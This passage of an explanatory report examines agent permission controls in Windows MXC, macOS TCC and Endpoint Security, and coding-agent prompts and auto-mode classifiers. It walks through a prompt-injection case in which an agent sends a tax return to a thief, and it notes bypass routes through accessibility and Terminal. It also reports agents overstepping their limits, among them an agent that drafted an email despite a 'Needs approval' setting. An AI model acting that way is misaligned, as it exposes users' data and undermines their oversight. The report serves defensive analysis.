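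| Email it to the thief through the user's mail provider | Goes through |
| Upload it to the thief's own server | Fails |
| Search the browser's folder for saved passwords | Fails |
| Delete the original invoices | Fails |
| Write a script that does any of the failed steps | Fails |
| Add another folder to the agent's own policy | Fails |

The policy prevents a lot of damage, and it also applies to scripts, which a check in the agent harness can miss. It doesn't stop the theft, because the tax return is in a permitted folder and the message goes to a permitted server.

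A narrower policy would stop the theft. If the agent can read only a folder that contains only invoices, it cannot open the tax return. Email is harder to restrict because the container limits which server the agent contacts, not whom it writes to. The developer could remove `mail.example` from the list of allowed servers and have a small program outside the container send the finished summary only to the accountant. An injected instruction could still spoil the summary, but the thief would not receive it.

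Even this simple policy would have been hard to enforce with the June preview. Microsoft listed filtering by network host as not yet supported on Windows, although Holmwood found code that attached firewall rules to a single container. By October, Microsoft's announcement *Microsoft Execution Containers* treated network destinations as an ordinary part of a policy.

Writing the list takes some trial and error, so MXC has three modes. Clubic reports that "enforcement" blocks anything outside the policy, while "learning" does the same and records each blocked attempt. "Permissive" lets the agent go beyond the policy and records what it used, though Windows' other protections still apply. These records are available only for process containers on Windows.

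A developer can run the agent in permissive mode for a week, review what it accessed and base the policy on that. If the agent did something it shouldn't have during that week, perhaps because of a hidden instruction, a careless developer would write a policy that allows the same behavior.

### From an administrator to one computer

In a company, someone other than the developer may want to set an agent's limits. Microsoft has described a way to do this for MXC that depends on Intune and on Entra, Microsoft's service for company accounts and sign-in. It can target a single agent, unlike the connector policies that Microsoft previewed in November 2025.

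1. An administrator writes a rule in Intune. It might require a certain agent to run in a container and let it read only the invoices folder.
2. The administrator ties the rule to the agent's identity, which Entra keeps separate from the employee's.
3. Intune delivers the rule to the company's computers.
4. When the agent starts, Windows builds a container with those limits and enforces them for as long as the agent runs.

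For an agent with an Entra identity, the June code passed a short-lived sign-in token to Windows and kept no copy. Windows then attributes the session's activity to that identity, so a reviewer could follow the same agent across many computers, which isn't possible with a purely local agent account.

The checks in the last step happen on the computer itself, so they are fast enough to cover every attempt to open a file and don't depend on a connection to Microsoft. But an administrator probably can't rely on a new rule to stop a misbehaving agent within a minute, because the rule has to reach the computer first.

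Much of this was still planned in late 2026. When Microsoft released MXC in October, it promised the Entra part and the management of containers through Agent 365 (its service for supervising a company's agents) "soon". The Intune rules were also still to come. *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that they would cover process containers in agents with MXC built in, and according to Clubic they would apply regardless of the permissions the developer had chosen. Presumably both the Intune rules and the developer's permissions will then have to allow an action.

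Administrators can already use Intune to control whether a managed computer may run Linux containers through WSL Containers, and to restrict where the containers' software comes from, according to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft gibt WSL Containers für Windows frei*. Neither setting limits which of the user's files a container can read.

Noureen (2026) reports in *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT* that Microsoft presented MXC as a governance framework for agents in companies at its Ignite conference in November 2026. She adds that organisations may have to modernise their identity systems first. This is plausible, because a company can't apply a rule to one agent if it can't tell its agents apart. At the conference, Microsoft also announced a finished platform that lets security products rely less on kernel drivers.

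Even after Ignite, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* described part of the attribution in the future tense. Its main example is a programming agent that runs in the developer's own session, where the log shows the developer's account. Microsoft writes that Windows can tag this agent's processes and that Entra "will help distinguish" its actions from a person's. So the agents people use most to run commands are also the least likely to have a separate account.

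### Which agents use it

GitHub's Copilot CLI, a programming agent that works in the terminal, was an early adopter and used process isolation for the code it generates. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) also lists as early adopters OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, and OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running autonomous agents. Hermes Agent planned to join them by using OpenShell.

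By general availability in October, the list included OpenAI's Codex, Replit (which builds apps from a description) and LM Studio (which runs models on the user's own machine). JC's *Microsoft transforma o Windows em plataforma para inteligência híbrida* (2026) reports that products from Anthropic and Perplexity would come soon, along with Meta's personal agent, Muse.

The developer decides whether MXC contains the code a model writes, a single tool, the agent harness or the entire agent. If only the generated code is inside, the harness keeps the user's full rights, and a built-in tool for reading files may keep them too. Someone choosing between two agents that both "support MXC" would need to ask what each runs in the container and whether the container is on by default.

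### Limits or watching

Microsoft bases its case for containers on the claim that "an agent cannot be its own security authority". Its October announcement gives the example of a programming agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to change the site's files and may need to read the live server's configuration to see how the site runs. It might then try to edit the configuration as the quickest way to finish, which could be a sensible step towards the goal but one the developer never meant to allow. A container blocks that edit regardless of the agent's reasoning.

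The case for putting limits ahead of monitoring follows quite naturally. A monitor has to recognise a harmful action among thousands of ordinary ones and react before it is complete, and the invoice errand leaves only seconds for that. A limit on folders requires no judgement about why the agent wants a file. It works equally well against a mistake, a hidden instruction and an agent pursuing something nobody asked for. (It does little about an employee who means harm, who can simply copy the file by hand.)

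The two approaches also fail differently. Something a monitor misses may go unnoticed, whereas a limit that is too tight stops the agent, and the user complains within minutes.

Those complaints lead to the best reply, which is that useful agents need wide access. An agent that handles invoices needs private documents and a way to send messages, which are also what a data thief needs. A programming agent has to install packages, run tests and download documentation from sites nobody listed in advance. Each time the policy blocks an agent, someone has a reason to allow another folder or address, and people rarely remove them later. After a year, the policy may let the agent do nearly everything the user can, even though it still runs in a container.

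Another reply is that, at general availability, policies were written mainly by agents' developers, who lose customers when an agent gets stuck and seldom learn of it when a document leaks. Developers know which files their tools need, and a limit they choose is far better than none. But users can't see from outside whether a developer chose the invoices folder or all of Documents, and in June even Microsoft's own software sometimes generated policies that allowed too much access.

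Companies can partly answer this once the Intune rules arrive. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) stresses that they will still have to decide what the rules should contain, including which folders a customer-service agent may open and who is responsible when it goes wrong. Exame also cites a PagerDuty survey of 1,250 professionals at large companies, 66% of whom had used AI tools against company policy. The survey covers AI tools in general, but it suggests that some employees will run agents their administrator doesn't know about. If such an agent doesn't have MXC built in, it has no container whose limits the administrator's rules could tighten.

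Home users have no administrator, so for now they mostly get the limits that the developer picked. One of Microsoft's demonstrations shows a better arrangement, in which Replit builds a program for tidying up files and works from a folder that the user selects. Selecting the folder is much like granting one of Hardy's capabilities, and the user does it with a particular task in mind instead of weeks beforehand. This works well when the right files are already together. Someone whose invoices are scattered through Downloads would have to sort them first, which is much of the work they wanted the agent to do.

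## Apple's permission system and monitoring interface on the Mac

When a user chooses a document in an app's Open window, macOS treats that choice as permission for the app to read the file and shows no prompt. For most other access to private data, macOS asks the user first through a system called Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), which Apple built for ordinary apps years before people ran agents on their Macs. Approved security software can monitor what programs do, and block some actions, through an interface called Endpoint Security.

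Both treat an agent like any other program. As far as Apple's published documentation shows, macOS has no agent-specific identity and no agent-specific log.

### How TCC reaches a decision

TCC covers the Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders, iCloud Drive and network volumes, according to Apple's platform security guide. *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* (2024) also lists contacts, calendars, photos, the camera and the microphone. The Eclectic Light Company's *Watching Mojave's privacy protection at work* (2018) traces one TCC decision through the system log of an older macOS version.

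1. A program tries to reach something protected, and a request goes to `tccd`, the background process that handles permissions.
2. `tccd` collects details of the program and works back through the programs that led to it. At the head of this "attribution chain" is the program that macOS holds responsible.
3. `tccd` checks the responsible program's entitlements, which are special rights built into an app's signature.
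4. `tccd` sends back its decision.

If TCC needs the user's consent and has no stored answer, macOS shows a prompt and saves the reply in a database. Huntress' *Full Transparency* describes one such record, whose fields include the kind of access, the program, the answer (0 for denied, 1 for unknown, 2 for allowed, 3 for limited), how the user gave it, and when it last changed. For the invoice errand, the record would amount to "this program, Downloads folder, allowed, 4 March", and none of these fields would hold information about the invoices or the accountant.

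A user can also grant a program Full Disk Access, which opens nearly everything on the computer, including Mail, Messages and Safari data. Apple intended it for programs such as backup software. Until 2026, a program with this permission could alter the user's consent database to give itself further permissions. Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* reproduces a report that Apple moved the database to a protected location in macOS 27. The Windows consent database has similar protection.

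### The program that answers for the agent

Many programming agents run in Terminal, the Mac's app for typed commands. Suppose the user with the invoices starts an agent there, and the agent runs a short Python script to list the Downloads folder. The script has no window of its own for a permission prompt. Commands run in Terminal use Terminal's privacy settings, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025), so the prompt names Terminal.

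Qt's *The curious case of the responsible process* describes a small test app that reads the calendar. When the developer opens the app from the Finder, the permission prompt names the app itself. When the developer starts it from iTerm, a terminal program, the prompt names iTerm instead.

Once a user clicks "Allow" for Terminal, anything that later runs in Terminal, including a different agent, can therefore access the Downloads folder. Many people have gone further and given Terminal Full Disk Access, because a command without a window can get consent only through its parent app, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025). In 2018, Terminal couldn't show a prompt for some protected data, such as calendars, and The Eclectic Light Company's *How privacy protection is enforced through the Attribution Chain* (2018) describes Full Disk Access as the way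 around this. Someone who turned it on then was thinking of commands they would type themselves. That permission now also covers, without another prompt, commands that a model chooses, possibly after reading a stranger's PDF.

An agent with its own desktop app is easier to recognise because the permission prompt names the app. But macOS normally treats helper programs as the responsibility of the app that started them, so an MCP server that the app launches would generally share the app's permissions, regardless of who wrote the server.

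A child process doesn't always receive its parent app's permissions. In *TCC Permission Inheritance Failure*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer complained that a Python helper was not receiving them. Quinn, an Apple support engineer, replied that macOS generally follows the chain from child to parent, but that the child can break the chain and macOS doesn't always follow it as a developer might expect. He gave a test app permission to monitor the keyboard, then moved the monitoring into a child process, which worked without a new prompt. His test confirms the general rule for only one permission on one version of macOS, so a developer or reviewer who needs to be sure about a particular agent would have to test it.

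An app can keep its access to a folder that the user picked in an Open window, even after the app quits. Tsai reports in *Privacy & Security Settings Don’t Show Intent-Based Access* that macOS doesn't show this access in the privacy settings. A user who once picked Downloads for an agent may not find it there when checking what the agent can read.

### Looking at the screen and clicking

Some agents take a screenshot, send it to the model, and click at the location the model returns. On a Mac this usually requires the screen recording permission and the accessibility permission, which lets assistive technology operate other apps for people with disabilities.

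The screen recording permission lets an app capture whatever is visible, bypassing Apple's picker for sharing a single window. Apple's 2024 prompt warned that a recording could include "personal or sensitive information", according to TidBITS's *Apple Reduces Excessive Sequoia Permission Requests, Shifts to Monthly* (2024). An agent that needs to see an invoice may also see a message that appears on top of it.

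Accessibility goes further because it lets an agent act through programs that have their own permissions. An agent without access to Downloads can still open Mail, start a message, click the attachment button and select the tax return in that folder. Mail then opens the file, so TCC would check Mail's permissions, not the agent's, and a log of file access would name Mail. macOS would probably also treat the agent's click in the file window as the user's own choice.

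According to Apple's security guide, accessibility and automation need the user's permission so that they don't circumvent other protections. Once the user has given an agent that permission, though, denying it access to a folder protects the folder much less than it seems to.

### Apple's changes for agents in 2026

At its developer conference in June 2026, Apple gave app makers non-binding advice on prompt injection. Crosley's *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection* describes a session in which an Apple security engineer borrowed Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the idea that a user is in most danger when an agent can read private data, encounters untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The invoice agent does all three. Apple recommended fixed rules as the baseline, reinforced by measures that work only some of the time.

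macOS 27 itself has some stricter rules. It denies a program access to the app data of other developers by default, where earlier versions asked the user, as Crosley, in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, explains. The user can still change this in the settings. Tsai's post also includes a report that Firefox's profile folder had become inaccessible from Terminal. An agent hunting for saved passwords would run into these limits even if the user never read a prompt.

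Company administrators could previously install a configuration profile that granted an app accessibility access on an employee's behalf. macOS 27.0 removed that ability, according to Apple's documentation as quoted in *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*. Administrators now have to use a privacy setting in declarative device management, Apple's newer system for managing its devices. The older profiles could still grant Full Disk Access in a beta of macOS 27, so an agent can receive that permission without the employee approving it.

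In October, Apple warned users that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history without users' full understanding. It said the risk would grow as agents became more autonomous. Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* connects the warning with a dispute over Muse, Meta's agent. Jason Aten, a technology columnist, said Muse had read his messages although he thought he had refused permission. Meta replied that he must have opted in.

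Shivam (2026) reports in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* that, according to Meta, Muse can read messages only if the user has turned on both Full Disk Access and a Messages connector. Full Disk Access is a macOS permission, but the connector is a switch inside Muse that macOS doesn't enforce.

In November, Apple added new controls to a test version of macOS 27.3. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) reports that "Choose Folders" is now the default button when someone adds an app to the Full Disk Access list. To grant access to everything, the user has to choose "Bypass System Protections", click a separate red button for each type of data, and enter a password. The screen warns that the Mac "will not be able to protect your data" from the app, according to Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*.

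Apple also split up the permission for controlling other apps. Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, reports that macOS 27.2 had a single switch covering email, contacts, the keyboard, the screen and control of any app. In 27.3, "Accessibility" is for assistive technology, and agents use "System & App Protection Override", which the user can limit to certain apps, for example allowing Mail but not Messages. An app with the unlimited version can see every window and capture every keystroke, according to an Apple support document quoted in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026).

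This is a clear improvement over one switch for the whole computer. The user with the invoices could give the agent access to only Downloads and Mail, which would protect the family photographs and years of messages, but not the tax return in Downloads.

The new controls have other gaps:

- Existing permissions stay in force, so someone who gave an agent Full Disk Access in the summer won't see the new warning unless they remove the permission and grant it again.
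- An app can't tell macOS which folders it needs, or find out which ones it has. Tsai points out that the developer must instead explain to the user which settings to change, and a developer who wants fewer support calls could simply recommend full access.
- Users can't grant read-only access. An agent that only needs to read the invoices can also delete them.

Tsai, who develops Mac software, adds that customers regularly write to him because TCC isn't working properly, for example when an app with a permission doesn't appear in the list.

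macOS 27.3 can also require an app to ask every time, and it shows an indicator in the menu bar while one app controls another. Some testers already wanted to hide the indicator, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026). TidBITS made a related objection in 2024, when Apple began repeating its screen-recording prompt every month. It argued that people who had approved an app once would approve it again and pay less attention to prompts in general.

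According to TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica*, the third beta removed options that had let testers turn off some of the new protections, and the final version had not been released as of early December. The same beta lets Siri AI, Apple's own assistant, manage files and folders. Viticci notes that Siri AI has capabilities comparable to Full Disk Access but doesn't appear in the Full Disk Access list or go through the same approval. A user who checks the list to see which agents can read everything will therefore not see Siri AI.

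It is also unclear how much control Siri AI leaves to other developers. One developer asked Apple in *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions* whether an app can mark an action as needing the user's approval first. In an August forum post, *Enhancement*, a vendor of agent controls requested a check before each Siri action and a local record afterwards. The requests suggest that developers couldn't find such features, but that is only weak evidence that none exist.

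### What Endpoint Security can see and stop

Apple introduced Endpoint Security in 2019 so that makers of security products would no longer have to put their own code in the kernel. Roethlisberger, an Apple security engineer, says it is intended for antivirus software, tools that detect and respond to attacks, and products that prevent data leaks. These products need an entitlement from Apple to use it.

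A product can subscribe to two kinds of Endpoint Security events: notifications, which arrive after something has happened, and authorization events, which arrive beforehand. The product answers an authorization event with "allow" or "deny", according to Apple's *es_auth_result_t* documentation, so it can use this operating-system hook to enforce a rule as well as report an action.

Events include many details about programs. When a program starts, the product can read its arguments and environment variables, according to Apple's *es_event_exec_t*. Apple's *es_process_t* lists the signing identity, the parent process and the process that macOS holds responsible. In the invoice errand, a product could see that a Python script opened the tax return, that the agent had started Python, and that Terminal was responsible for both. It could then block the agent's script but let the user open the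 same file, whereas TCC doesn't distinguish between programs run from Terminal. To do this, the product has to recognise the agent and follow its child processes, because macOS doesn't label them.

The user's request is mostly missing. The program's arguments include it if the user typed it in the command that started the agent, but not if the user typed it later.

Network monitoring is newer and less settled. Phorion's *Reverse Engineering macOS 26.4's Undocumented Socket Bind Events* describes how Apple added seven events in macOS 26.4, including ones for network connections, but labelled them only as "reserved" and did not document them. A company that builds a product on these events risks Apple changing them.

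Since macOS 15.4, products can also receive an event when a TCC record appears, changes or disappears. According to 9to5Mac, security researchers had wanted this for years because it lets them trace a permission request to the program behind it, though the first version was rough. Objective-See uses a test program to show that the event identifies the kind of access, the program receiving it, the process that caused the request and the reason for the decision. Elastic's rule *Suspicious TCC Access Granted for User Folders* uses these events to raise an alert when certain processes gain access to Desktop, Documents or Downloads.

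Endpoint Security sends these events when the stored permission changes. If an agent was granted a permission in March and uses it in June, the record doesn't change, so the product receives no permission event, though it can still receive one for the file. The system log may help, since in 2018 it named both the command and Terminal for a single request. Endpoint Security only delivers events and the product has to store them, so a home user without such a product has no Endpoint Security record to consult.

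### The Mac and Windows compared

| | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The program that macOS holds responsible, which may be Terminal | The program calling a registered connector, with a separate agent account for some tools |
| Question to the user | May this program reach this data or control this app? | May this program use this connector? Separately, may the agent use six personal folders? |
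| Record | Stored answers, plus system events if a security product collects them | Stored answers, plus events for consent and for calls to registered connectors |

Both systems identify the program making a request by tracing back through the programs that launched the process. Windows' registry does not accept Command Prompt or PowerShell as the caller, whereas macOS will name Terminal in a prompt and store the user's answer under that name. File permissions are more specific on the Mac, where a user can allow access to Downloads but not Documents, but Windows records more about the agent's use of tools, at least when the tools are registered.

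TCC checks access to protected folders whether the agent uses an MCP server, a script or a plain command, and developers don't have to register anything. This brings it closer than Windows' registry to meeting Anderson's condition that a check must always be invoked. Full Disk Access removes much of this advantage, and people who run agents in Terminal have often turned it on.

Windows has the advantage when an agent runs under its own account, because Apple offers no accounts designed for agents. A Mac user can create a second account for the agent by hand, and some people give the agent its own computer, a practice that Engadget says helped cause a shortage of Mac minis in 2026.

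## Permission prompts in coding agents, and how people answer them

Windows and macOS both leave many decisions about agents to the user, so their controls depend heavily on how people answer permission prompts. The best evidence comes from coding agents, which write, test and run software for programmers. Programmers have probably answered more agent prompts than anyone else, and they can read a command better than most people. If prompts work badly for programmers, they are unlikely to work well for someone who just wants to send invoices to an accountant.

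### From "ask" to "allow everything"

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads some files, edits two of them, installs a package and runs the test again. Coding agents handle these steps in roughly four ways.

- Ask each time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, started out this way. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, it could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a command or use the network.
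- Allow listed commands. The user writes a rule, or clicks "don't ask again", and the harness stops asking about matching commands. A rule for one test command is narrow. A rule for Python is very broad, because an agent can write a Python program to do almost anything.
- Allow everything. Claude Code's name for this setting is `bypassPermissions`, and some users call it "YOLO mode".
- Let a model decide. A second model reviews proposed actions, approves or blocks them, and involves the user only occasionally. Claude Code has "auto mode" and OpenAI's Codex has "Auto-review".

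The last of these is becoming the norm. In August, Anthropic switched new sessions on its individual and team plans to auto mode (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October it said that most of its other apps on those plans would follow.

### How often people say yes

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the company was reporting 97%. Both numbers come from Anthropic's own usage data, and it doesn't say how many prompts or users they cover or why the rate rose.

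A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If only one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a programmer who judges every prompt perfectly will still approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval and only 3% of individual actions. The gap suggests that users may check individual actions less carefully, though they may also reject a plan simply because it is a poor way to do the task.

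Anthropic obtained more direct evidence from a controlled study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

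The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a wrong answer, and people paid to finish a task may click faster than they would on their own work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells an agent that gets more done when it stops less often. Still, ordinary users would have to be much more careful than these testers for the prompts to be a reliable safeguard.

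People without a software background did much better in a different setting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those 7. They saw only 18 prompts, each of which described the action in plain words, including the amount or the recipient. Yan's result suggests that people can use a prompt when it describes the consequences, though the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the better result to wording alone.

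Many programmers have set their coding agents to prompt them less often. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules covered Python or another interpreter. It also found that 62% of users had turned off all prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts off.

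Some of this is a change in how people supervise. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give agents more freedom. According to Anthropic, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They watch for it going off course instead of checking each step. This requires them to be at the screen and to notice problems in time.

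Programmers describe their own habits more favourably than the tester study suggests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (people could pick more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

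People respond less and less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. As Salerno and colleagues recount, security researchers had already found habituation to computer warnings, and studies of Android permissions had found that users paid limited attention to requests and often didn't understand them. Research on browser warnings also showed that their presentation affects how people respond. Designers of coding agents therefore had good reason to expect the problem, and Anthropic says it saw approval fatigue within weeks of releasing Claude Code.

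### The cost of reading every prompt

Anthropic estimates that permission prompts require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. In Yan's study, participants took 142 seconds on average to answer 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. A programmer might need 30 seconds to open a script and see what it does, or 3 seconds for a quick glance.

| Prompts in a day | 3 seconds each | 8 seconds each | 30 seconds each |
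|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 minutes | 7 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 200 | 10 minutes | 27 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 32 | 1.6 minutes | 4 minutes | 16 minutes |

Few people will spend an hour and forty minutes a day reading prompts from an agent that is supposed to save them time. The table also leaves out the time they need to get back to what they were doing. With 200 prompts, people will realistically either glance at them or turn them off.

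The bottom row assumes 84% fewer prompts, or 32 instead of 200. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that reduction for Claude Code's sandbox, which uses isolation features in macOS and Linux. Inside the sandbox, the agent can change files in its working folder and contact approved servers without asking, and it has to ask only when it needs something else. A programmer could read 32 prompts properly in less time than it takes to spend 8 seconds on each of 200. The 84% comes from Anthropic's internal use, with no further details of the method, and programmers elsewhere could easily see a smaller reduction.

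### Letting a model decide

Auto mode in Claude Code is meant to keep tool calls under review without involving a person in most of the reviews.

1. The harness lets through tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, along with commands that the user's narrower rules allow. It ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python command.
2. It also lets through edits inside the project folder, because programmers can normally review and undo them.
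3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the action. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same information again with more reasoning.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to step in.

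The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files it has read. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to get an action approved, and a hidden instruction in a file doesn't reach the classifier directly. In the invoice errand, the classifier would receive the user's request to email a summary to the accountant and the agent's proposed email, which sends a tax return to an address the user never mentioned. The classifier would have a good chance of blocking that email, whereas folder consent in Windows would not.

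Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Number | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real cases where the agent went further than an employee wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The quick check alone missed fewer of them, 6.6%, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Anthropic added the slower check to reduce these interruptions and accepted more misses in return. Automatic approval therefore trades safety against convenience much as prompts do, except that the company makes the choice for everyone.

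In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the project's shared history, which the user probably didn't mean to request.

Auto mode did far better than people on the dangerous commands from the tester study, blocking 937 of the 1,053 (89%). The human testers had also approved 110 of the 116 commands it missed, so adding their check would have caught only six more.

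Results from other tests vary widely. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety, attacked auto mode with cases built to find its weaknesses, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. This was partly because the agent made many of the risky changes by editing project files, which the classifier never checks. Even a file edit that is easy to undo can do harm before anyone notices, for example by changing the settings of a live service.

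Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with all prompts off and no classifier, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. Automatic review made a clearer difference in Codex, where it reduced the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to about 6%. OpenAI has since released a newer version of the reviewer.

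Data from real sessions support the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is tentative because a model did the grading and people who choose auto mode may use it for different kinds of work. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. When Anthropic first released auto mode as a preview, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the mode in isolated environments.

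### What users can change afterwards

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. They compared how users state their wishes in each system, how the system turns those wishes into rules, and how it enforces the rules. They also tried five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, ChatGPT in chat mode, and ChatGPT in agent mode, which controls a remote browser.

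Three aims came up repeatedly in the research. Twelve systems tried to reduce the user's work, eleven gave their rules a precise formal meaning, and twelve enforced rules deterministically instead of leaving the decision to a model. No system fully achieved all three.

None of the 21 systems comes with a proof that its enforcement code does what the policy requires. Hardly any software has such a proof, so its absence doesn't mean the code fails. A formal proof is still the most convincing way to meet Anderson's condition that people can verify an enforcement point. Michael and Roesner acknowledge that such proofs are difficult but argue that they are worth the effort, because enforcement code is a relatively small part of an agent and verifying it would give strong guarantees about the safety of the whole system.

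Only six of the research systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Two others learned from users' answers but gave them no way to undo what the system had learned, so someone who approved one deletion in a hurry might then find the system treating deletions as acceptable.

Commercial agents generally did better, with some exceptions. Michael and Roesner found no way inside Claude Cowork to withdraw a folder permission from a session that already had it. In the Claude chatbot, they set a tool to "Needs approval", but Claude still created an email draft without asking; its stated reason was that it had inferred permission from their request. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser. Michael and Roesner tested these agents in May and June 2026, so some of the behaviour may have changed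 since, and they couldn't inspect the companies' code.

### Who is responsible after "Allow"

A critic could argue that permission prompts move responsibility to users without informing them. The company that makes the agent knows how often its model goes wrong and which commands tend to cause damage, while the user sees a line of code and has a few seconds to decide. Clicking "Allow" gives the company a record that the user authorised the action, but the user has learned nothing more about its effects. If the action destroys a month's work, the record makes the loss look like the user's decision.

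Good evidence supports the claim that prompts don't inform people. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without its effect on the files. For instance, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

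Yan's participants reported high levels of control with every system, including the one that blocked the fewest unwanted actions, where they approved most of those actions themselves. Prompts can apparently make people feel in control without helping them much.

The obvious objection is that users know something nobody else does, namely what they want. If a programmer says "clean up my branches", only the programmer can say whether that includes the copies on a shared server. Users also get the benefit of the agent's work, and someone who turns off every prompt has usually had a clear warning. (In Claude Code, one way to do it is an option called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.)

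But this objection only justifies asking users what they want, not whether a command is safe, which the company is usually better able to judge. Anthropic similarly writes that a non-technical user of Claude Cowork shouldn't have to judge shell commands, and that administrators should set an absolute boundary instead. It considered prompts workable in Claude Code because most of its users were developers, but the tester study casts doubt on that too.

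### Asking less, or asking about something else

A popular way to reduce prompt fatigue is to prompt only for actions that people can't undo, such as deleting files without a backup. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. The decline from 17% to 5% in the tester study also suggests that shorter runs of prompts help. But 17% is still very low, so fewer prompts alone aren't enough.

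Yan's study gives another reason for caution. One group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% in the group that was asked about each action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then mostly approved the prompts. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the standing-rules group, which makes the comparison a little less reliable. Perhaps setting a rule makes people feel that the system is already protecting them.

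Choosing which actions should require a prompt is also hard. Nobody can reliably take back a sent email, but sending one is the purpose of the invoice errand. The user would see the prompt every month and might soon stop reading it. Showing the attachment and the recipient's address in the prompt would at least help.

Another proposal is for the user to approve a plan for a whole task, after which the harness allows only the steps that belong to it. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with this kind of question, although it doesn't show that they notice dangerous steps. The system also has to decide which actions a task includes, and most of the auto mode classifier's mistakes that Anthropic examined were in this decision. In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025), developers write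 rules beforehand for different user intentions. The prototype blocked over 99% of attacks in the researchers' own tests and reduced usefulness by about 9%.

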